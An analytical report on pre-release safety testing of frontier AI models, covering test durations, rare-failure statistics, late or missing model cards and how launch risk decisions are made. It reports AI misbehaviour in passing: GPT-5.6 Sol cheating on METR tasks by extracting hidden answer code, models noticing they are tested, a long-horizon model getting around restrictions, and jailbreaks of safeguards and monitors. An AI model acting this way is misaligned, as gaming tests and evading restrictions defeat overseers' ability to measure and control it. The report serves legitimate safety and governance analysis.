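| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, starting four weeks before release | miclchen |
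| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
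| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | First checkpoint 12 days before release; no formal assessment | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month, from 3 June | OpenAI |

Most of these periods are well under 20 business days, but the sample is unrepresentative because it leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed, such as the early access to o3 that OpenAI gave the British and American institutes. The periods also don't shorten steadily over time. OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, and the shortest period in the table is for a model from Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution.

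Charnock and colleagues argue that in about three weeks or less, evaluators can use basic prompting, red teaming and existing benchmarks to find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build supporting software for the particular model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. A short test is therefore most likely to miss whatever is new about a model, and its errors are likely to understate what the model can do.

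The clearest example is Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time. Readers could at least see that the assessment was missing, whereas a reassuring score from a weak test would have been harder for them to discount. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

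A longer testing period has a drawback besides delay. If testers start 20 business days before the launch, the developer may change the model a good deal before release, as Charnock and colleagues concede. Testers can get early access to the final checkpoint only if the developer finishes the model and then waits to launch it. Otherwise, a sensible compromise is for testers to develop the tests on an early version and repeat the important ones at the end, which requires them to be free in the last week.

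Some questions would stay open even with plenty of time. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and could read its unedited reasoning, but still got no reliable measurement because the model cheated so often. In some cases, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could manage tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. It judged from other evidence that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR also considers it impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release test whether training is merely teaching models to hide misbehaviour from monitoring, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

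Other evidence becomes available only after a model is released. In March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for those weeks without a major incident. A company may fairly cite the need for such evidence as a reason to release a model gradually, but it is a poor reason to shorten the tests that can be done beforehand.

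Some slower work no longer has to fit around a launch. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and two researchers later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that a single test conversation goes well is 0.9999, and the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

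1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers who run 5,000 conversations have about a 39% chance of seeing a failure, so they would probably see nothing wrong. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 conversations and 95% with 30,000. A failure rate of this size is realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's replies, or about one in 11,600, would break the company's harassment policy.

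The same formula applies when testing finds no failures. If 5,000 conversations produce none, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,700. If 30,000 conversations produce none, that limit falls to about one in 10,000. For a product that handles a million conversations a day, those limits correspond to about 600 and 100 failures a day.

The automation defence works for this kind of testing. A company that can run 5,000 test conversations a day needs six days to reach 30,000, but with six times as many machines it needs only one. It spends more money and gets the same evidence five days sooner. If a company used to run 5,000 conversations by hand over a month and now runs 30,000 overnight, its testing is both shorter and better.

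The calculation is valid only if the conversations are independent, and in test sets they often aren't. Say a team writes 300 prompts and runs each one 100 times, which gives 30,000 results. If the failure depends on the subject of the prompt, and only one subject in 10,000 triggers it, the chance that any of the 300 prompts hits it is about 3%. Adding machines only repeats the same prompts faster. Raising that chance requires different prompts, which someone has to write or collect from real use.

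Testers also have to recognise failures when they occur. If an automated grader catches 80% of them, the chance of detection in 30,000 conversations drops from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are more of a burden. A grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real failures that the team should expect. A person then has to read every flagged conversation to identify the real failures. For example, METR's automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs as possible cheating, and staff who read them decided that 14 were real cases.

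### What more computing can and can't replace

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 is the strongest evidence so far for Heidecke's argument. OpenAI reports in the system card that it used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that get past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. The best attack it found succeeded in 10% of a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI then added protections, and that attack's success rate fell to zero.

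OpenAI also simulated the model's release. It took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automated grader then looked for violations. OpenAI estimated from the results that sexual content that broke its rules would probably rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real ones. A handful of people could not have measured such small changes in a reasonable time, and the method largely solves the problem of unrepresentative prompts.

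This simulation is less informative about long conversations. The new model writes only the final reply, and GPT-5.5 wrote the earlier replies that the user was responding to, so the simulation can't show whether the new model would have led the user somewhere worse over an evening. Developers can have a second model play the user through hundreds of turns, which takes far less time than a real relationship with a chatbot. But someone who knows how people behave in a crisis has to judge whether the imitation is realistic, and adding chips doesn't speed up that review.

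More trials don't help either when the model behaves differently because it suspects a test, since they make the score more precise but no more accurate. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of one set of trials and 9% of another, and cautioned that this limits what the low rates of sabotage it found can establish.

Expert attackers also found serious weaknesses that OpenAI's large-scale automated search had not eliminated. AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making improvements in between. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks, often within hours. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because AISI could see the exact wording of the rules and the safety system's reasoning, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI also doesn't state how much of the automated search it had finished by then.

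Repair is the hardest part to hurry because each round has to wait for the one before. In each round, engineers have to reproduce an attack, change the safeguard, check that ordinary users can still do their work, and give the new version back to the testers. The four private organisations had more than a month for this with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI released the model before AISI had completed a round without finding any.

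## Late and missing model cards

A late model card proves only that the company published it late, though the company may also have rushed or skipped its tests. People outside the company often take lateness as a sign that it did, because they can see when a card is published but seldom see test plans or the dates of test runs. The date of OpenAI's late card for GPT-4o, for instance, adds nothing to what staff had already told reporters about the testing.

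### Four explanations

The most serious explanation is that the developer hadn't done the tests. Test logs that begin after the release would support this, as would staff confirming that nobody ran the tests. A published card may also be evidence if it has no results for a danger that the company's own framework covers, or if it relies on results from an older model. This evidence is weak on its own, since companies also withhold results they have.

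Alternatively, the developer may have begun the tests and launched before finishing them. Some run dates would then fall before the launch and others after it, and early drafts of the card would have gaps. Outsiders would see new results added with each update, but they would see the same thing if the company had finished every test before launch and published the results in instalments.

A card may also be late because the company had finished the testing but not the writing. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* and found that the system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words, so a short delay could be innocent. Finished results and a reviewer's approval, both dated before the launch, would support this explanation. It becomes harder to believe as the delay grows, because if reviewers had a full internal report before the launch, turning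 it into a public document shouldn't take months.

Finally, the company may believe it was not required to publish a card because the release was a preview, a variant of an earlier model or not a frontier model. The best support for this claim would be a rule that the company wrote down before the release and had applied to similar models. The label should also fit how many people could use the model. Even if the claim is sound, it does not show whether the company ran the tests.

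More than one explanation can be true of the same model. A company might finish its tests for offensive content before a launch and its tests for weapons knowledge afterwards.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, and advertised that it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". TIME reported that within days the company had made it available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

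On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card when the model went into production.

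Both statements can be true, and the policy Doshi described has some support. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and says in a footnote that Google released that model only as experimental. But calling a release to hundreds of millions of people an experiment is a stretch. Google also didn't keep to the policy, because it published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, while it still called the model a "preview".

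That first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said the company had run evaluations and red teaming "prior to release". It gave scores from automated tests of Google's content rules. It also listed tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which cover dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no results and promised a report "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the missing results suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. He said Google might also have finished testing and adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote both him and Google, which called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

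Google added results for the severe dangers on 28 April, 34 days after the release. Its updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, from 9 May, reported that the model had reached none of the framework's critical levels but had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, the model solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months.

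Google doesn't date these tests in either version. If it had the cyberattack result before 25 March, it released the model knowing of the warning and told the public a month later. Otherwise, it released the model before it had the result.

Two details suggest that at least some of this testing came after the release. In the statement of 2 April, the spokesperson mentioned development and assurance evaluations, which Google lists separately from the framework tests in the April card. In the May version, Google wrote that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets its warning thresholds well below the critical levels, so if a model stays under a threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. On that reasoning, Google could have released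 Gemini 2.5 Pro before testing it for these dangers.

The April card suggests that Google did finish the framework tests before the 25 March launch, because it lists them among the work done "prior to release". But Google wrote that card for the 16 April preview, so the phrase might refer to that date, and Google dropped it from the May version. Google had probably finished its everyday content tests by 25 March, but it may not have finished the framework tests for severe dangers. Dated test logs would show whether it had.

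The figures in the May version are also unlikely to be the ones Google's reviewers saw in March. In April Google reported that the model was 12.6 percentage points better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at following instructions safely. In May it reported a gain of 4.3 points for the same model, because it had recalculated its results with "new and improved evaluations".

Google was slower still to describe the outside testing. The April card didn't mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that it used some, but it didn't name any until August, when it told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK's AISI. It also said that AISI had received the model only after the March release. According to the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's external testing programme concentrated on the 6 May version and didn't test the final one. The 6 May version appeared six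 weeks after the first release, so the programme's findings on it could not have informed the decision to launch in March.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google, OpenAI and other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on its capabilities and risks, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The clauses that Google's critics quote set no deadline for publishing.

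Sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking these promises in an open letter that the activist group PauseAI released on 29 August 2025. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". That was accurate, but a reader who didn't know when AISI got access could easily think AISI had checked the model before the launch.

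The complaint about outside testers is stronger than the one about the delay. Even the campaign group PauseAI, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, claims only that the late card violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It calls Google's silence about government testing an explicit violation, and it has a good case, because Fortune asked Google about that testing directly in April and Google didn't answer until August.

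An older pledge applies more directly to the missing model card. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn judge that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

### Variants and models "not at the frontier"

Several other releases between February 2025 and March 2026 had a late model card or none of their own. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Parv Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) drew attention to the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models ("SOTA" means state of the art). Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies, questioned Google about Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The main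 evidence for Grok 4 is xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

| Release | Card | Developer's explanation | Later correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | 22 days after release | It had done "rigorous safety testing" | None | TIME |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None planned | "Not a frontier model" | None | Kahn and Nolan |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Last updated 20 August 2025 | None reported | TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release a safety report, but the card has an earlier date | TIME, xAI |
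| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | None of their own; GPT-5.4 Thinking had one at release | None specific to these two | The critics added that Pro is probably the same model with more computing | Mahajan |
| Google's Deep Think update, 12 February 2026 | None at release; Gemini 3.1 Pro had one a week later | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations applied | Google added that it had done further evaluations | Gallagher |

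In its statement about deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI in effect claimed that it had done the tests but not yet published the results. Outsiders can't check this without test dates.

The argument about GPT-4.1 is partly reasonable. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same week with a card, outperformed it on many benchmarks. If those stronger models were below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, GPT-4.1 probably was too. But their results can't show how reliably GPT-4.1 refuses harmful requests. Results for GPT-4o can't show this either, since OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable.

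Mahajan noticed the gap in the Pro models by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. Pro scored notably higher, and OpenAI had published no Pro safety results for comparison. Commenters then pointed out that others had raised the same complaint about o3-pro, and that Pro probably runs the ordinary model several times and picks the best answer.

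The correction helps OpenAI, because its framework calls for testing a model at its strongest settings, which would cover much of what Pro can do. But OpenAI has also treated the difference as important. It tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology because, according to the GPT-5 card, extra computing can raise scores and the model was close to the "High" threshold. The explanation that no separate card was due would be convincing if OpenAI stated that its tests of the later models used as much computing as Pro does. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters.

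Google's explanation for Deep Think is the hardest to accept. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. Gallagher suspects that it was running on the unannounced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mahajan's post reports that 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same puzzles, which makes the suspicion plausible, although longer reasoning could explain some of the jump.

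Google had also been stricter with earlier versions of Deep Think. It published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* in August 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted that Google held back the Gemini 3 version that November while safety testing continued. If Google did run additional evaluations in February 2026, as it told the Midas Project, the fault was in publication, and a dated summary of the results would have answered the question.

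### Cards in the second half of 2026

For the releases that outsiders can check, the main developers mostly published model cards promptly in the second half of 2026. Google lists cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. The 3.8 Flash card came 106 days after the card for 3.5 Flash, on 19 May. This matches the span given in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), so Google probably published those two cards on the day of release.

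OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the first days of September. By 10 September, Campsie and colleagues had collected OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and could link to an outside analysis of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so both documents appeared at most about ten days after the releases. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6, from August, the first Grok model with extensive documentation. This is a little unfair to xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported assessments of weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control.

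Google has also become more open about outside testing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026, the same day it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, has more than 90 pages, including sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation.

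It is still unclear what counts as a release. Google gave its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders on 28 October (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*) and released it generally on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). When Google added another model's card to its list on 5 November, the list had no entry for Carbon. Google may have published the safety results elsewhere, or it may consider a card due only at general release. A restricted release to defenders is a much better reason to wait than the "experimental" label was in 2025, because far fewer people could use the model.

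Researchers who compare model cards have mostly studied their contents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rates how detailed each developer's tests are. For biological and chemical risks, it rated the detail high for Claude 4 Opus and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no tests for DeepSeek R1. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that cards for models anyone can download often have safety sections that warn of harmful content without describing any test. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 models, lists release dates only by month. None of the three counts the days between a model's release and its card, though this would be simple to track.

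### Prompt cards and hurried tests

A model card published promptly does not prove that testing was unhurried, because a team can write up a short test as punctually as a long one. OpenAI published its card for o3 within a day of the release, in the same month that the *Financial Times* reported that testing had been shortened.

A rule that the card must appear on launch day can add to the pressure on testing. Someone has to write the card in the same final weeks in which the team tests the last checkpoint, and the team has to cut short or leave out any test still running when the text is due. The easiest way to save time is to reuse earlier results. Google disclosed that it did this in part for the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It repeated some of the cyberattack tests but relied on the March version's results for weapons, AI research and deception. Google explained that the March version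 had stayed below the warning thresholds in those areas. This is a reasonable argument if the two versions were as similar as Google believed.

A model card's publication date can reveal little about how long testing took, as Google's 2026 Flash models show. The cards for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash came out 23 days apart, and those for 3.7 and 3.8 came out 20 days apart. Both gaps are shorter than the EU code's 20 business days, or about four weeks. Google may still have tested each model for longer than that, since work on one can start before the previous one launches. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also describes the model as based on 3.6 Flash, so it may have needed less new testing.

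Readers could judge this for themselves if developers gave the start and end dates of each test and identified the checkpoint, as METR did in its log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but developers seldom do. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* is a close reading of cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It warns that readers can only partly trace a company's judgement back to its "decision record" when the documents don't connect test results to safety claims, and those claims to the remaining risk.

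## The difference between a considered risk decision and a default

Every developer releases models with some risks untested, because no set of tests covers everything users will do. An untested risk is therefore poor evidence of carelessness until it is clear how it went untested. A considered risk decision means that someone with authority knew what was missing and accepted a stated risk before the launch, whereas in an unrecorded default, the launch date determined how much testing was done and no record shows that anyone weighed the risk.

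### The parts of a considered decision

The person who decides must be able to stop or delay the launch. A test lead who knows every gap but can't move the date can only warn someone else. At OpenAI, considering the risk falls to company leaders, because they can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

That person also has to know in some detail what the team left untested. "Testing was tight" is too vague to weigh, but an executive who reads "We ran no conversations about self-harm longer than five turns" can ask what might go wrong and how long the missing test would take.

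A considered risk decision requires a real alternative, such as a later date, a smaller release, an older model or a launch without the risky feature. If nobody would have moved the date for any reason, the approval was a formality.

The decision-maker needs a standard to compare the risk with. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. What counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement, but a reviewer can at least ask whether the evidence meets the standard. The framework has no comparable threshold for everyday harms, so whoever approves a chatbot's handling of a user in crisis has to find a standard elsewhere.

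The decision-maker should also hear from the people who disagree, in their own words if possible, because objections can disappear when a report is summarised for executives. Finally, the decision-maker must accept the remaining risk before the launch. An explanation written afterwards is less reliable, since its author already knows how things turned out.

A decision can meet all these conditions and still be reckless, because someone may understand a danger fully, hear every objection and accept a risk that no reasonable person would. In court, a considered decision can be worse for a company than a default, since a careful memo about the risks would help a family like the Raines prove that the company knew of them.

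### Four cases

Whether anyone considered the risk and whether anyone recorded it are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Recorded at the time | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone weighed the risk** | A considered decision with a record | A considered but unwritten decision |
| **Nobody weighed the risk** | A form signed without thought | An unrecorded default |

OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is fairly close to a considered decision with a record. The company suspected that the model was "Critical", then gathered more evidence, ran additional evaluations, and published its conclusion on 1 September. Anyone can check what OpenAI believed about the danger on that date. A complete record would also name the person who approved the release and include any objections.

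The fallback plan for GPT-4o may be an example of a considered but unwritten decision, if the preparedness representative's account is right and nobody wrote the plan down.

A company can have a signed, dated record of a risk decision that nobody really made. For example, an executive might receive a 100-page test report on the evening before a launch, along with a form that has a box marked "residual risk acceptable". Ten minutes later the executive ticks the box and signs the form, and the explanation under the box is copied from the previous model's form.

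In an unrecorded default, a team might plan three weeks of tests with long conversations, receive the final checkpoint two weeks late, and stop testing after one week because the launch date has arrived. Nobody asks what the other two weeks would have covered. This can happen even in a company that could have made a proper decision, if the testers who know what is missing never speak to an executive who would be willing to wait. After several such launches without visible harm, people may stop noticing the gap, a drift called normalization of deviance.

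Without a record, outsiders can't tell whether someone considered a risk and accepted it or nobody weighed it at all. Later testimony may settle the question, but the witnesses will have reputations to protect. A single launch can also involve more than one of these cases. With GPT-4o, it is possible that someone considered the short time for catastrophic-risk tests but nobody weighed the lack of systematic tests for long conversations about self-harm.

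### The common argument, premise by premise

Critics of rushed launches seldom set out their whole argument. It usually has these steps:

1. The company shortened its safety testing.
2. The shorter testing raised the expected harm.
3. The company's leaders knew this.
4. They accepted it for commercial gain.
5. Therefore, they ranked the launch above safety.

Both sides agree that the GPT-4o evaluations took a week. OpenAI told *The Washington Post* that it would allow more time in future, which suggests that a week was too short. Nobody has published the original plan, so the cut in testing time may still have been small.

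A test prevents harm only if its result changes something, and more hacking tests on GPT-4o would almost certainly have confirmed the rating. But expected harm depends on what people could know beforehand, so if longer testing had even a small chance of revealing a fault that OpenAI would then have fixed, cutting it raised the expected harm at least slightly. The same is true of almost any shortened test, including many that were sensible to shorten, so the claim that expected harm rose matters only with some estimate of how much.

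Mira Murati was warned that time would be short, but that is different from being warned that a particular danger had gone untested. The lawyers' unsourced allegation that Sam Altman overruled safety staff would come closer to showing that leaders knew of such a danger. Critics can fairly say that leaders who set a date and hear complaints about it should ask what is missing. But that accuses them of failing to find out about a risk rather than knowingly accepting one, a difference that matters to the Raine family's claim of intentional misconduct.

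The commercial motive is plausible. Fortune (September 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety against winning over developers as both prepared to go public. But companies face commercial pressure at every launch, including the ones they delay, so pressure alone can't explain why they rushed a particular one. Leaders may also believe that a release will help users or teach the company something about safety. Mixed motives don't excuse them, but the choice of date can sometimes reveal which motive mattered most. If OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward to one day before Google's event, as the lawyers allege, publicity is the most likely reason, because a one-day lead does almost nothing for users or safety research.

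A company can accept a small risk for a large benefit and still care more about safety than about launches. A parent who drives a child to a party also accepts a small risk of a crash, without ranking the party above the child's life. A critic who claims that the company put launches first needs to show that the risk was too large for the benefit, or that the company repeatedly chose launches over safety.

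Some insiders allege a pattern of putting launches ahead of safety. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that Jan Leike's complaint was about the company's direction over several years. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, PBS covered a similar charge that the companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. But safety concerns do sometimes stop a launch. OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra that autumn after the model failed the company's safety tests. Executives can stop a launch more easily over a failed test than an unfinished one, however, because a failed test gives them a definite result. With an unfinished test, they would have to give up the launch date over a problem that may not exist.

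If the short testing was a default, the argument fails at the third or fourth step, because leaders who never considered the risk didn't accept it or rank one priority above another. A better criticism would be that they ran the company in a way that let the launch schedule determine how much testing was done. This is also serious, because the same thing will probably happen at the next launch. Critics can establish it without proving what anyone was thinking.

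### When a delay is worth its cost

A considered decision would include some comparison between the cost of waiting and the harm that waiting might prevent. In its simplest form, a delay for more testing is worth its cost if

*q* × *f* × *H* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that more testing finds a serious flaw, *f* is the chance that the developer then fixes it, *H* is the harm avoided and *C* is the cost of the delay.

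Suppose the flaw would cause $2 billion of harm and the developer has an 80% chance of fixing it. If *q* is 2%, the delay prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × $2 billion = $32 million of harm, so it is worthwhile if it costs up to that amount. If *q* is 0.5%, the limit is $8 million.

If the delay would cost $20 million, the break-even value of *q* is 1.25%. An executive who puts the chance at 2% should wait, and a colleague who puts it at 0.5% should launch, even if they agree about everything else.

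Both of them could truthfully say, "We expected it to pass." This is a claim about *q*, but it is too vague to settle the matter, because a model with a 98% chance of passing and one with a 99.5% chance are both expected to pass. The claim needs support, such as results from a nearly final checkpoint and evidence that little has changed since.

A company's record of past launches gives limited support for a low estimate of *q*. If its final tests found nothing serious in 12 models in a row, and the launches were alike and independent, the company could be 95% confident only that *q* was below about 22%. It would need about 240 clean launches to be equally confident that *q* was below 1.25%. No developer has a record that long, and new models differ too much from old ones for past launches to count equally, so the estimate has to come mainly from evidence about the model being launched.

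Recent evidence doesn't support assuming that *q* is always tiny. Government testers broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, and further evaluations of Astra confirmed a danger that had been only a possibility. But few of the flaws testers find would cause $2 billion of harm, and if *H* is small, a delay may not be worthwhile even when *q* is high.

A low *q* can also be misleading, because it combines the chance that a flaw exists with the chance that the extra testing would find it. If there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw and the test would catch it 40% of the time, *q* is 2%. With a worse test that would catch it only 4% of the time, *q* falls to 0.2%, but the model is just as dangerous. For GPT-4o, another week of testing with single prompts about self-harm probably had a *q* near zero, while a different test might have been well worth delaying the launch for.

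The value of *f* depends on whether the company would act on bad test results. If it would launch regardless, *f* is zero and more testing prevents no harm. A fallback, such as an older, tested model, raises the chance of avoiding the harm because the company can use it without first repairing the new model.

A delay also means losing sales and whatever users would have gained from having the model sooner. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that safety monitoring would add 20% to OpenAI's computing overhead during development, and warned that a pause in training would mean longer waits for new models. A company should count only the losses that the delay itself adds, which excludes the monitoring because it would pay for that whether it launched this month or next.

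### What the formula leaves out

The sum doesn't show that the developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while users and strangers may bear most of the harm. If the company in the example expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, through damages and lost customers, the delay is worth $3.2 million to the company and $32 million to everyone together. The company could calculate its own costs and benefits correctly and still launch too early. A company making a considered decision should therefore record whose harm it counted.

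An average also doesn't show whether harm can be reversed. In the formula, a 2% chance of losing $2 billion equals a certain loss of $40 million. A society can repair many losses of $40 million, but nobody can reverse a death, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Many people would also refuse to put a price on a life, or would object that the people at risk never agreed to it.

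This is one reason to use thresholds for the worst dangers. Under its framework, OpenAI can't justify launching a High model without adequate safeguards by citing the cost of a delay. The formula is more useful for harms below those thresholds, where a developer has to make trade-offs and has fewer rules.

The harm avoided, *H*, should include only the harm that finding a flaw before the launch would prevent. If the company would notice the flaw within an hour of release and switch the feature off, another month of testing would prevent little harm. Developers who defend fast releases rely heavily on this argument.

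### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a model, watches how people use it, and uses what it learns to improve the protections and the next model. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected very advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practise for it by treating existing models with outsized caution, so OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It says it learns from each one how to make the next one safe, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

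OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3 in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, so a longer test before release might have concentrated on the wrong dangers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example. OpenAI had given some staff a model that could work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions that earlier models had accepted, which OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks. The company also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve.

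Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then saw no serious evasion for several weeks. These results are encouraging, though a test built on known failures is weaker evidence about new ones. The episode looks like a considered decision because OpenAI had an alternative and used it, but the public knows about it from an account the company wrote afterwards.

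The example supports releasing a model to a few people first much more than it supports shortening the tests before a wide release. A small group limits the harm while the company learns, but GPT-4o's text features went to millions of people at once. A limited release also works only if the company is looking for the right fault and can withdraw the model. Some harms appear slowly, such as a lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot, and a few weeks of monitoring could easily miss them.

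OpenAI calls tests before deployment "essential" and argues for using them together with monitoring. It also accepts that it may have to restrict some models to trusted users or controlled settings. The case for iterative deployment is not a reason to skip a useful test that the company could have run before launch.

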